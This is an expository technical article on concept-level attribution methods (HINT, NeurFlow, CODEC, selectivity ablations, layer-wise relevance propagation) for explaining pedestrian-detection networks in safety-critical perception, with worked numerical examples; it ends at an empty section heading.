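# Concept-level attribution for object detectors in safety-critical perception

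## What a detector computes and what a concept attribution adds

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with an object class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers and railway engineers use detectors to find people and obstacles in camera images. A detector learns from labelled images, and its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, so reading its code does not reveal why it boxed one person and missed another. Researchers using concept-level attribution look for the reason in the network's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes between image and output. They link these units to things a person can name, such as a wheel or a leg, and rank them by how much each contributed to a given detection.

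In an example street scene, a parked car hides one of a pedestrian's legs and part of the torso, leaving the head, an arm and the other leg visible. A second pedestrian stands in full view on the far pavement. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) has a separate error category, "environmental occlusion", for pedestrians hidden by objects, as the first one is, rather than by other people. Such pedestrians are hard to detect. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, and 3% of the visible ones. Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared miss rates when individual joints were hidden and when they were visible. The average gap was 21.1% for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2% for the upper body and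 4.7% for the head.

The *AEB Pedestrian* page of Euro NCAP, the European body that rates car safety, lists a test from 2020 in which a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) still includes a version of it, with an articulated child dummy and an obstruction on the near side of the road.

### One street image through a detector

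*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) divides detectors into two-stage and single-stage models. Two-stage models, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions likely to hold an object and then classify each region. Single-stage models, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), predict boxes and classes in one pass. A newer line of detectors uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict the whole set of objects at once. The single-stage design is the easiest to follow, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example.

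The street image enters as a grid of pixels, say 640 by 640. The first part of the network, the backbone, is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarser grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Each feature map is one channel, and a layer can have several hundred channels. Most work on convolutional detectors treats the channel as the unit of explanation. A unit's activation is its value for a particular image, either at one location or pooled over the map.

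A middle part, the neck, combines feature maps of different resolutions, which helps detect objects of different sizes. The last part, the head, turns the combined maps into predictions. The dense head of YOLO26 returns 8,400 candidates per image, one for every cell of three grids (80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20). Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score for each class.

The raw class score is a logit, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

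Several neighbouring cells usually produce nearly the same box around the same pedestrian. Detectors traditionally remove these duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes of that class that overlap it too much, then repeats with the next highest. YOLO26 can still work this way, but its default is a second head trained with one candidate matched to each object. That head needs no suppression step and returns at most 300 detections. The surrounding software then usually drops detections below a confidence threshold.

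This last step makes a miss hard to explain. If the half-hidden pedestrian's score falls below the threshold, the final list contains no box for that person. The low-scoring candidates from the dense head still exist inside the network, and the analyst has to pick one of them to explain.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar explanation of an image model is a heatmap, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output. A heatmap is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction on one image. A global explanation describes what the model has learned in general. An image classifier may output only the word "horse", so a heatmap adds a location.

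A detector already outputs a location. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, observe that heatmaps for detectors often resemble the predicted box and then add little. If the heatmap for the half-hidden pedestrian highlights the visible leg, the network may have picked up the shape of a leg, the texture of denim, or the vertical edge where the body meets the car. The heatmap looks much the same in all three cases, but the failures would differ. A network that relies on leg shape would fail when the car hides both legs, one that relies on denim would fail when the pedestrian wears a skirt, and one that relies on the edge might mistake a lamp post for a person.

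Heatmaps are more useful when the evidence lies somewhere unexpected. In *Det-LIME* (2026), a Faster R-CNN detector for harbour seals mistook a patch of black ice for a seal. A heatmap for that detection showed which image regions had driven the false alarm, which the box alone could not show. The same method can help show whether a detector relies on the animal, its surroundings or both, though *Det-LIME* warns against reading the maps as maps of anatomy. In the street scene, a heatmap could show that the parked car is raising the pedestrian score, but not what about the car raises it.

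### From hidden units to a ranking

To compute a concept-level attribution, the analyst first chooses a layer and the units to analyze within it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the model as f = g ∘ h, where h turns the image into activations at the chosen layer and g turns those activations into the output. The units can be single channels or directions. A direction has one weight for every channel in the layer, and its value for an image is the weighted sum of the activations.

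A concept attribution links what the detector computes to something a person can name. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear". Kůr and colleagues define it more formally, as a function that gives each image a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Supervised methods start from labels. For example, an analyst collects images with and without legs and checks whether some unit or direction separates them. Unsupervised methods start from regularities in the activations, and a person then names them by looking at typical images. Some methods link units to whole object classes instead of parts.

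The third step is the ranking, which requires a single output to explain. For a detector, this is usually the class logit of one chosen box. Dreyer and colleagues start from the "pedestrian" logit of, say, box 17, set every other output to zero, and use relevance propagation to divide the score among units, working back through the layers. They call the result "glocal" because it combines global information (what a unit responds to across many images) with local information (its share in this detection). The calculation does not use the four box coordinates, so the ranking helps explain why the network classified the object as a pedestrian, but not why the box ends at the car's bumper.

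Three claims about the half-hidden pedestrian are easy to confuse at this point. Suppose the unit in question is channel 41.

An analyst can tell from a single run of the network that channel 41 is active. This means the image contains some pattern the channel responds to, but that pattern may belong to a second pedestrian across the road.

The claim that channel 41 represents "leg" is about many images, so no single image can establish it. The evidence has to show that the channel's activation is high where there are legs and low elsewhere, including on things that merely look like legs.

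The statement "channel 41 contributed to this detection" is a claim about one logit. In the last layer of a typical convolutional head, the logit is a constant plus the sum of each channel's weight times its activation. If channel 41 has a weight of 0.4 and an activation of 2.5, it adds 1.0 to the logit. If the full logit is 2.0, setting the channel to zero lowers it to 1.0 and reduces the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73.

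By this arithmetic, a channel must be active to contribute, but neither being active nor representing "leg" guarantees that it does. Channels that don't represent "leg" can also contribute. For example, a channel that responds reliably to legs may be active because of the second pedestrian and add nothing to the box around the first. *Why Fake?* (2026), on a classifier of faked images, makes the same distinction and computes separate maps for where a concept is present and how much it contributes. Dreyer and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this distinction by switching off channels in two YOLO detectors, starting with the most active channels in one run and those with the highest attribution in another. The class logit fell less when they ordered the channels by activation.

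A ranking by contribution can also miss the effect of absent evidence. Suppose the car hides both legs and channel 41 goes to zero. Its weight times its activation is then zero, and switching it off changes nothing, so the channel drops out of the ranking. Yet the missing leg evidence may be the reason the score is low. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what evidence was lacking, which matters at least as much as what contributed when a pedestrian is behind a car.

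Three common ways to compute a concept's share of the output are to remove the concept, to insert it, and to multiply its value by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to the concept. Kůr and colleagues prove that these methods agree exactly when the step from concepts to output is linear apart from a constant. With nonlinear layers in between, they can disagree, and the analyst then needs a separate test of which ranking of concepts matches what the network uses.

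### Units and concepts do not pair off

The example so far assumed that channel 41 stands only for legs. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. They cite the common explanation that a network stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so concepts have to share units. Their experiments concern general vision models, but *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same problem for convolutional channels, the kind of unit that YOLO detectors have.

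In the street scene, if channel 41 responds to both legs and car wheels, its contribution of 1.0 to the pedestrian logit may come from the parked car, in which case the label "leg" is wrong even though the number is correct. Bağcı and colleagues trace each strong activation of such a unit back to the units in the previous layer that caused it. They group activations with similar causes and split the original unit into one subunit per group. The subunits add up exactly to the original, so the network's output stays the same, and each subunit is easier to name.

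The opposite case is a distributed concept, which the network spreads over several units. Lee and colleagues therefore consider it too simple to pair one unit with one concept, and describe directions as the standard choice today. *CE-FAM* (2025) gives an example from an image classifier, in which an earlier method had labelled several neurons "fish", all of them pointing to similar regions of the picture. A ranking of single units can miss a distributed concept. If six leg channels contribute 0.2 each, their total of 1.2 exceeds a wheel channel's 0.9, but a list of the top five units may still show the wheel and none of the legs.

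### Who reads the rankings, and what they have to decide

Developers are the most frequent readers of concept attributions. They want to know whether the detector relies on the person or on something that tends to appear near people, and then they decide what training images to add or whether to retrain. Mistakes at this stage do relatively little harm, because the next test run can expose them.

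A safety assessor decides whether there is enough evidence that a system is safe for a defined use. The assessor reads a ranking as one item in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe for that use. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from carmakers, suppliers and institutes, places interpretability beside robust training, uncertainty estimates, formal testing and other mechanisms. Most of these address only one weakness, and the survey concludes that a safety argument will in many cases need several of them.

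If a manufacturer claims that its detector recognises pedestrians by body parts and not by background, an auditor has to decide first whether the concept ranking is sound, and then whether it supports the claim. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list legal compliance and contesting automated decisions among the uses of explanations.

After an accident, investigators ask broader questions. With its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into a Waymo robotaxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. NHTSA asks whether the vehicle exercised appropriate caution near a school, how it is meant to behave there, and what it did after the impact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that Waymo maintains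 the vehicle performed exactly as planned. NHTSA's document does not attribute the collision to a detector error. A ranking of hidden units could help investigators determine what evidence the system used to detect the child, but not whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

For assessors and auditors, a feature missing from a ranking can matter more than the features in it. Kůr and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be complete. In the first, the concept values retain enough information to reproduce the model's output. In the second, the contributions φ₁ to φₖ and a baseline b add up to that output: f(x) = b + φ₁(x) + … + φₖ(x). Both senses compare the explanation with the network, so if a detector has learned nothing about crutches, an explanation of it can be complete in both senses and have no entry for crutches. The assessor starts instead from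 a list of what can occur on the road, such as children, people on crutches, and people whose legs are hidden behind a car. Even when the contributions add up exactly, the assessor still has to ask whether the ranking includes every feature that matters for safety.

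## Assigning hidden units to object classes: HINT, NeurFlow and contribution modes

To find the units for "leg", an analyst needs images with labelled legs. Class labels such as "pedestrian" are easier to get, because developers already need them to train the network. Several methods therefore assign units to whole classes and rank the units by how much they matter to each class. Researchers have developed and tested these methods on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but not on detectors.

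### HINT: scoring units for "animal", "mammal" and "carnivore"

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) studied convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to arrange the classes in a tree, so that a husky is also a canine, a carnivore, a mammal and an animal. They wanted to know whether units had learned to represent the higher levels of the tree, although the training labels covered only the lowest.

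HINT first collects image regions. A layer with 512 channels has 512 activations at each location of its feature map. HINT computes how sensitive the class score is to the activations at each location, scales the result to between 0 and 1, and keeps the locations with values of at least 0.5. For a husky image, these locations become examples of "canine", "mammal" and so on up the tree, and the remaining locations count as background.

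The next step is to train a small linear classifier for each concept. It takes the activations r₁ to rₙ at one location and returns L(r) = σ(α₁r₁ + … + αₙrₙ), where σ is the sigmoid function and the α's are learned weights. The "mammal" classifier learns to separate mammal regions from background and from the regions of other concepts.

Wang and colleagues rank the units by their Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Ranking the units by their weights α would treat each unit as independent of the others.

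### The Shapley value for three units

Let v(S) be the score that the classifier reaches when only the units in the set S are available. Put all n units in some order and add them one by one. Each unit's contribution in that order is the amount by which the score rises when it joins. The Shapley value φ of unit d is its average contribution over all n! orders:

φ(d) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(units before d, and d) − v(units before d)]

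In an example with invented scores, units A and B both respond to legs and duplicate each other, so either alone or both together score 0.6. Unit C responds to heads and always adds 0.2, so all three together score 0.8.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
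| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages add up to the full score of 0.8, and C ranks last. Switching the units off one at a time reverses the ranking. The score falls to 0.6 without C, but it stays at 0.8 when only A or only B is off, because the other leg unit compensates. The Shapley value gives both leg units credit for a contribution that either could make alone.

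A layer with 512 units has 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many to compute the exact value. HINT estimates it by drawing a random subset of units, replacing the activations of all the others with random values, and comparing the classifier's output with and without the unit in question. Averaging over many draws took about five minutes on one graphics card.

HINT departs from the textbook definition by taking the absolute value of a unit's average effect in each region, so a unit that lowers the "mammal" score looks the same as one that raises it. The supplement to *HINT* lists additivity to the full score as a property of the method, but taking absolute values breaks additivity whenever a unit has a negative average effect in any region.

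### What HINT found

In one of the last layers of VGG-19, an older convolutional classifier, unit 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it contributed to "canine". Unit 199 scored highly for both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier also marked the wheels of cars. Maps of unit 199 show that it is active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels. It may therefore help to identify cars by being inactive, which an unsigned score can't show.

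Accuracy depended heavily on the depth of the layer. The "mammal" classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in the late one.

To check the rankings, Wang and colleagues trained "animal" classifiers on only the top-ranked units and used them to draw boxes around birds. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 50%. They then repeated the test with randomly chosen units.

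| Network | Top 10% of units | Random 10% | Top 80% | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

The ranking clearly picks out informative units in ResNet-50 and Inception v3. In VGG-16, a random tenth of the layer does nearly as well as the top-ranked tenth, so a high rank means less there. The scores also give no natural cutoff. In a 768-unit layer of Inception v3, 711 units scored above zero for "animal", and Wang and colleagues kept the top 10 or 20.

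HINT has two further limitations for safety assessment. Its scores measure how much a unit helps the added classifier L, which the analyst trained, not how much the unit contributes to the network's own output. HINT also cannot handle concepts outside its tree or below the level of the class labels. For a class called "pedestrian", it could rank units for "pedestrian" or "living thing" but not for "leg".

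### NeurFlow: tracing groups of units back from the output

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) starts at the network's output and works backwards. It cuts images of one class, say "bee", into patches of different sizes and finds the 50 patches that most strongly activate the "bee" output. It then looks in the layer below for the core concept neurons, the small set of units whose removal would change this top 50 the most.

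There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 512, so NeurFlow ranks the units with a shortcut called integrated gradients. This method scales a unit's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the output's sensitivity to the unit over those steps, and multiplies that average by the activation. NeurFlow keeps the 16 units with the largest absolute scores. Each then becomes a target, and the procedure repeats on the layer below.

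NeurFlow next handles polysemantic units by sorting each unit's 50 patches into clusters of similar patches. It groups units whose clusters match, so a unit with two kinds of patches can belong to two groups. It scores the link between a group and one in the next layer by summing the scores between their members. GPT-4o, a language model, then names each group based on its patches.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, with 50 randomly chosen classes. Switching off the core units hurt accuracy more than switching off the same number of random units. The difference was largest in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where accuracy fell to nearly zero without the core units but hardly changed without the random ones. When they kept only the core units, the networks retained much of their accuracy, though results were unstable with 4 or 8 units per target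 instead of 16.

Their "bee" example concerns whether a network relies on an object's surroundings, which is close to what a developer of a pedestrian detector would want to know. Earlier work used image captions to suggest that ResNet-50 associates bees with flower petals, but this is only a correlation. Cao and colleagues found one group of units for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. Most images that the network wrongly labelled "bee" scored highly for petals and green background. Switching off those groups changed the predictions from "bee" to something else, while switching off random units had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network used the surroundings.

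The choice of method still affects which units are identified as critical. When the lists were the same length, another method, NeuronMCT, chose 72% of the units that NeurFlow chose in ResNet-50, while a third, NeuCEPT, chose only 49%. In the examples that Cao and colleagues compared, switching off NeurFlow's groups changed the predictions more than switching off NeuCEPT's. An assessor given one list of "critical units" should know that another published method might choose different units for half of it.

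Cao and colleagues also tested whether their lists were complete, in the limited sense that the listed units are enough to recognise the class in the test images. Adding 50% more units had almost no effect on accuracy in ResNet-50, but improved it by 25% at one layer in GoogLeNet.

### CODEC: patterns in what units contribute

HINT learns its concepts from activations, and NeurFlow names its groups by what activates them. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead look for patterns in the contributions, using a method they call CODEC (contribution decomposition).

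For each image, CODEC takes the highest class logit and uses integrated gradients to divide it among the channels of one layer. A channel's contribution can be negative even though its activation after the usual ReLU can't be, so a strongly active channel may be lowering the score. Melander and colleagues did this for 50,000 ImageNet images, which took about four hours for ResNet-50. The result is a table with one row per channel and one column per image.

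They then split the table into "modes", sets of channels that tend to contribute together. Suppose a layer has four channels, and their contributions to one image are 0.9, 0.45, 0 and 0.1. A mode with weights (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and a strength of 0.9 gives 0.9, 0.45, 0 and 0, which matches all but the small fourth contribution. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few components, learns the modes without seeing class labels. The analyst assigns the modes to classes afterwards by checking which ones are strong in images of each class.

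In the middle layers of ResNet-50, modes learned from contributions matched the classes better than modes learned from activations, and they better identified the channels the network relies on. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues switched off 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and nothing else. The approach also worked for all dog breeds at once, although "dog" was not one of the training labels.

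Results were weaker overall for the vision transformer ViT-B, but they gave the clearest argument for measuring contributions rather than activations. In the model's deeper half, switching off the channels most active for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Some of these channels apparently work against the class there, so ranking them by activation would have been misleading.

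Melander and colleagues drew their test images from the same 50,000 images they had used to find the modes, so it is unclear how well the modes apply to new images. They also built the modes from positive contributions only. In the half-hidden pedestrian example, a channel that responds to the car and lowers the "pedestrian" score could cause the detector to miss the pedestrian, but that channel would not appear in any mode.

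### Do class-selective units matter?

A simpler way to assign units to classes is to look for units that respond to one class and little else. Whether such units matter to the network has been in dispute since 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

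where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean for all the others. A unit that averages 3 on pedestrians and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index runs from 0, for equal responses to all classes, to 1, for a response to a single class.

Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. If selective units were important, removing them should do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to none. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign that selective units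 matter more in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Accuracy on a class fell by about 28% on average when they removed the five units that mattered most to it, and by more than 40% when they removed ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

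Both findings hold because one concerns overall accuracy and the other concerns accuracy in individual classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier result in their own networks, where removing selective units lowered overall accuracy less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy in the worst-affected class.

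Selectivity is still an unreliable label. Zhou and colleagues used it to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, and they were right for only 38% of the units, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

A unit's position in the network also matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50, starting with the most class-selective. This did more damage than removing random units in the last main block, but less in the earlier blocks. They suggest that selective units in the earlier blocks are left over from the first stage of training, when the network relied on them more.

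Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object to removing single units. If several units do the same work, removing one has little effect and the analyst wrongly concludes that the work is unimportant, as with units A and B above. They instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. A ResNet-18 became over 2% more accurate, and a ResNet-20 kept its accuracy with selectivity reduced by a factor of 2.5. With selectivity close to zero, the ResNet-20 lost only about 2%. Networks therefore don't need selective units to perform well. But this finding concerns what training can produce, whereas an assessor has to judge one particular trained network, which may well depend on its selective units.

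Large weights also do not reliably identify the important parts of a network. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin et al., 2026) compared the largest 10% of individual weights with the 10% whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most.

For safety work, the class-by-class result is more useful than the average. If one of a detector's ten classes is "wheelchair user", a loss of 20 points in that class lowers the average by only 2. A developer who removes units to shrink a network and checks only the average could miss this. Selectivity can suggest which units to examine, but showing whether they matter requires switching them off, alone and in groups, and measuring every class separately.

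### What changes for a detector

An ImageNet photograph has one label, so an analyst can compute a unit's mean activation for "dog" by averaging over all the dog images. Street images contain many objects, and if nearly every image shows both pedestrians and cars, a channel that responds only to legs will have almost the same average for "images with pedestrians" as for "images with cars", so its measured selectivity will be close to zero. Detector training data include labelled boxes, and averaging inside them would help, but the box around a half-hidden pedestrian may also contain part of a car.

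CODEC explains one number per image, and Melander and colleagues use the highest logit. A detector with 8,400 candidate boxes and 80 classes produces 672,000 class scores per image, and the highest would often belong to a parked car and almost never to the person behind it. An analyst could choose a box and a class for each object of interest, but the contribution modes would then depend on that choice. NeurFlow requires the same choice because it also starts from a single output.

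Switching off units in a detector can also damage the predicted box without changing the class score. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and switching off some units shrinks the predicted box to its top 45 pixels. The overlap falls to 45%, so a test that requires 50% counts the person as missed, but a ranking based only on class scores would treat those units as irrelevant. Damage to a classifier appears as confusion between classes, because a classifier always chooses some class, whereas a detector can return nothing or report a person where there is none. The analyst has to count both kinds of detector error for each class.

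Finally, classes share units. HINT's unit 445 served four levels of the animal tree, and pedestrians and cyclists both have heads, arms and legs. *UnAct* (2026), which describes a way to make a network forget a class, measures this sharing in a 512-channel layer. The channels selected for a class captured 4.38 times as large a share of that class's activation as of the other classes' activation. This ratio fell to 3.19 and then to 2.54 as more classes used the layer. If a developer presents a set of channels as a detector's "pedestrian units", the assessor should therefore also ask how turning them off affects the detection of cyclists.

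## Ranking channels in YOLO detectors: relevance propagation and prototypes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can trace a chosen class score for a single box back through the detector's layers. Since 2022, researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, which helped develop LRP, have used the method to rank the channels of three YOLO detectors.

### Dividing one score among the channels

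*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. Each unit's share is called its relevance. LRP then divides each share among the units one layer further down, and so on down to the pixels.

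When the network runs forwards, unit i sends unit j the amount z_ij, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. Unit j adds up everything it receives to get z_j. On the way back, unit j already has a relevance R_j, and unit i gets the fraction that matches its input:

R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Unit i usually feeds several units in the next layer, so its own relevance is the sum over all of them:

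R_i = Σ_j R(i ← j)

Suppose unit j has a relevance of 1.0 and receives input from three channels. A leg channel has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A shoe channel contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and a wheel channel contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The contributions sum to z_j = 2.0. The channels share unit j's relevance in proportion to their contributions, so they get 0.75, 0.50 and −0.25. The wheel channel's relevance is negative because its contribution lowers z_j. If the leg channel also gets −0.10 from another unit, its total relevance is 0.65.

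The three shares add up to 1.0, the relevance of unit j. Bach and colleagues call this property conservation and require it at every layer, so the relevances in any layer add up to the output score f(x).

Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. Splitting unit j's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input would give the three channels 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. These also add up to 1.0, but the wheel now appears as evidence in favour. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

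Conservation is also only approximate in most networks, because units usually add a constant, the bias, to their inputs. If unit j has a bias of 0.5, z_j rises to 2.5 and the channels get 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. These shares sum to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is due to the bias. An analyst can spread this remainder over the channels or leave it out, but should report which.

### The ε, γ and z⁺ rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because z_j is then close to zero and the fractions become very large. Researchers have proposed several variants to control this, and Dreyer and colleagues compare three of them on detectors.

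The ε rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator to prevent division by zero. ε is often set to 10⁻⁶, which rarely changes the result. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive inputs. For a positive z_j, it replaces the fraction with (z_ij + γz_ij⁺) / (z_j + γΣz_ij⁺), where z_ij⁺ is z_ij if positive and zero otherwise. γ is often set to 0.25. The z⁺ rule ignores negative inputs and divides the relevance among the positive ones.

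The table shows each rule applied to a relevance of 1.0, first with the inputs from the example above and then with a wheel channel that sends −2.4, which makes z_j only 0.1.

| Rule | Inputs 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 | Inputs 1.5, 1.0, −2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ε (10⁻⁶) | 0.75, 0.50, −0.25 | 15, 10, −24 |
| γ (0.25) | 0.71, 0.48, −0.19 | 2.59, 1.72, −3.31 |
| z⁺ | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |

The relevances in each entry add up to 1.0, apart from a trace that ε absorbs, yet the leg channel's relevance in the second column ranges from 0.60 to 15. The ε rule stays closest to what the network computed, but these swings build up over dozens of layers and make the ranking noisy. The z⁺ rule is the most stable, but it doesn't show that the wheel counted against the pedestrian.

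*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that analysts have to tune these parameters, or mix rules, for each dataset. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more broadly that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report them with the ranking. They also note that in networks with ReLU activations and no biases, the ε rule gives the same result as multiplying each activation by the gradient. A developer who gives an assessor a channel ranking should therefore name the rule, its parameters and the layer.

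To prepare YOLO detectors for relevance propagation, Dreyer and colleagues merged each normalisation layer into the convolution before it and added explicit summing steps where parallel branches meet. These changes don't alter the detector's output. In the first layer they used a flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly over a unit's inputs and so makes the final heatmap smoother.

### Isolating one box and one channel

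In L-CRP, the version of the method that Dreyer and colleagues built for detectors and segmentation networks, every output except the class logit of the chosen box starts at zero. For box k and class y, the start value is

R(b, c) = f(b, c) if b = k and c = y, and 0 otherwise.

Propagating relevance from the half-hidden pedestrian's box ranks the channels differently than propagating it from the second pedestrian's box, although the activations are the same.

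A channel has one relevance value at each location of its feature map, and the sum of these values is its place in the ranking. This does not yet reveal which part of the image the channel responded to. For that, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, add a condition to LRP. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) multiplies the relevance of every unit in the chosen layer by 1 if it belongs to the selected channel and by 0 if it does not:

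R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_jc · R_j

Here c is the selected channel, and δ_jc is 1 when j = c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a leg channel has a relevance of 0.9, a head channel 0.7 and a wheel channel 0.4. To explain the leg channel, CRP keeps the 0.9, sets the other two to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap sums to 0.9, apart from what biases absorb, and shows where the leg evidence came from. If the heatmap lies on the pedestrian across the road, the channel has contributed to a different person's box.

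Computing each such heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass through the network. Methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image and rerun the detector can take minutes per image.

Because LRP starts from the logit, it can have a negative amount to divide when the detector nearly missed a pedestrian. A candidate with a confidence of 0.27, for example, has a logit of −1.0. Suppose a leg channel adds 0.5 to this logit and a car-door channel subtracts 1.5. The basic rule correctly gives them 0.5 and −1.5. The z⁺ rule considers only the leg channel and gives it the full −1.0, as if the visible leg had caused the low score. An analyst who explains low-scoring candidates with this rule could easily conclude that features which raised the score had lowered it. Dreyer and colleagues use a version of the γ rule that favours negative inputs when their sum is negative, and it gives the two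 channels 0.36 and −1.36.

CRP can also sum relevance over only part of the image. An analyst could select the strip where the pedestrian's body meets the car and check which channels drew evidence from it. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) does this kind of calculation for classifiers of cats and dogs, counting the biases separately. Half of the evidence from an animal's head ran through a median of 24 to 31 channels in a late layer with 512 channels, and through 65 to 87 in an earlier one. About a quarter of the evidence in the ten leading channels for the head came from elsewhere, and two or three of those channels were also among the ten leading channels for the body. So even where labels such as "head" are roughly right, a short list of channels covers only part of the evidence.

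An analyst can also trace relevance in the other direction, from a channel down to the channels that feed it. For an image of a bee-eater, a bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they called "animal on branch" to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers one layer below. Picking the top channel in each layer this way is quick, but it can miss the combination of channels that carries the most relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) compared this method with a direct calculation of each combination's relevance in a VGG-16 classifier and found that it often missed the top combination.

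### Giving a channel a meaning

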